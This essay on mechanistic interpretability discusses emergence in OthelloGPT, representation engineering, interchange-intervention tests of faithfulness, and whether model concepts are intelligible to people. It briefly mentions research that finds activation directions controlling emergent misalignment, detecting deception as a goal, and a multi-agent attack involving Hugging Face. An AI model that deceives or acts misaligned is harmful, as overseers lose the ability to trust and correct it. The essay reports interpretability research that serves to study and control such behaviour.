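Water molecules are all alike, and their collective behaviour comes from simple interactions. Language models are harder to judge because training adjusts every weight individually, and the models absorb an enormous amount of structure from human text. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that, at one extreme, training might just match a model's internal variables to all the variety in its data, leaving no compact description to find.

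Krakauer and colleagues' best-known candidate for emergence is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, although the network had never received a picture of one. If the network uses this representation to choose its moves, its behavior could be described much more simply, since a board has just 64 squares, each black, white or empty. But another study described the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the board representation to choose its moves.

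They insist that nobody can settle such questions from a model's outward behaviour alone. So although they start from complexity science, as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, their criterion is a reason to look inside models more closely.

### Top-down or bottom-up?

Hendrycks and Hiscott also want to study the inside of models, and they favour representation engineering. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They say it has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge.

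Kästner and Crook count this as mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in effect do the same in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They point out that biologists find mechanisms at every level. A neuron's firing is one step in a mechanism of the brain, and the opening and closing of ion channels is a mechanism within the neuron. Neither level is the "real" one, so they think interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism.

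The work on emergent misalignment supports them. Some researchers compared average activations, which is a top-down method, and others used a sparse autoencoder. Both groups found directions that control the misalignment. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to start and how to divide the funding.

A higher-level description can be wrong, wherever it comes from. Millière and Buckner compare reading information out of a network to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with good enough equipment might be able to do this, but it wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. To show that a network uses some piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

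Geiger and colleagues make this test precise. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that a group of its neurons holds the sum a + b. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and it answers 6. We then run it on 4, 5 and 9, where the group should hold 9. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the group's values with those from the second run. If the proposal is right, the answer should be 9 + 3, or 12. If the neurons hold b + c instead, it will be 1 + 14, or 15. If it is still 6, the neurons don't affect the answer.

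The proposed algorithm is a faithful simplification if every such change to the network has the same effect as the matching change to the algorithm. In practice the match is usually imperfect, and researchers measure it by the share of swaps that have the predicted effect. Replacing Texas with California was a test of this kind.

An explanation has to match more than a model's final answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match as well. For example, an account of the Clock network also gives the right sums for the Pizza network, but it doesn't describe the Pizza network's intermediate steps.

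### Better for which question?

A higher-level description isn't necessarily a better explanation. "It predicts the next token" is short, true and high-level, but it explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a "redescription fallacy", in which people infer from a model's training objective that it only predicts tokens and therefore can't reason. This inference confuses the objective a model was trained on with the mechanisms it developed. It also ignores the later training that most models receive.

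Some higher-level explanations are better for certain questions. One is the theory that explains grokking by the efficiency of circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real components, trace causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. They exclude the efficiency theory because it relies on a hypothetical measure of efficiency. The theory can't explain how the network adds, but it correctly predicted ungrokking, the return to memorising, which doesn't follow from the step-by-step account of the addition.

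Williams and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. The best division depends on whether we want to control the network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Some divisions are still worse than others, because a false claim about what some neurons do will fail the swapping test whatever our purpose is.

### Alien concepts and groups of agents

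Even a perfect method would be of limited use if models rely on concepts that people can't understand. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that an AI's reasoning comes from processes people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the field depends on a similar assumption. They call a concept alien if it matters to a model's behaviour but no explanation could make it intelligible to people. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important about a model or, in a weaker version, most of it. They leave arguing for the principle to future work.

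Kästner and Crook are hopeful because scientists have often invented concepts when they lacked the right ones. For instance, Olah and colleagues borrowed the idea of a recurring circuit pattern from systems biology. Such examples are encouraging, but published successes are a biased sample because researchers are much more likely to write about features they can name than features that baffled them. A fairer test would be to choose features at random, weight them by their effect on the model's behaviour, and count the ones that people could explain well enough to predict what happens when those features change.

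Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention another limit, which doesn't depend on strange concepts. Mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, explains a model in isolation, but the systems that act in the world may also include tools, memory and other agents. They expect groups of agents to have properties that are poorly explained by analyzing each agent. Someone with a flawless account of the model that most of the Hugging Face attackers ran on would know how an agent responds to any given message, but to explain the attack they would also need to know which messages the agents sent, who read them and when.
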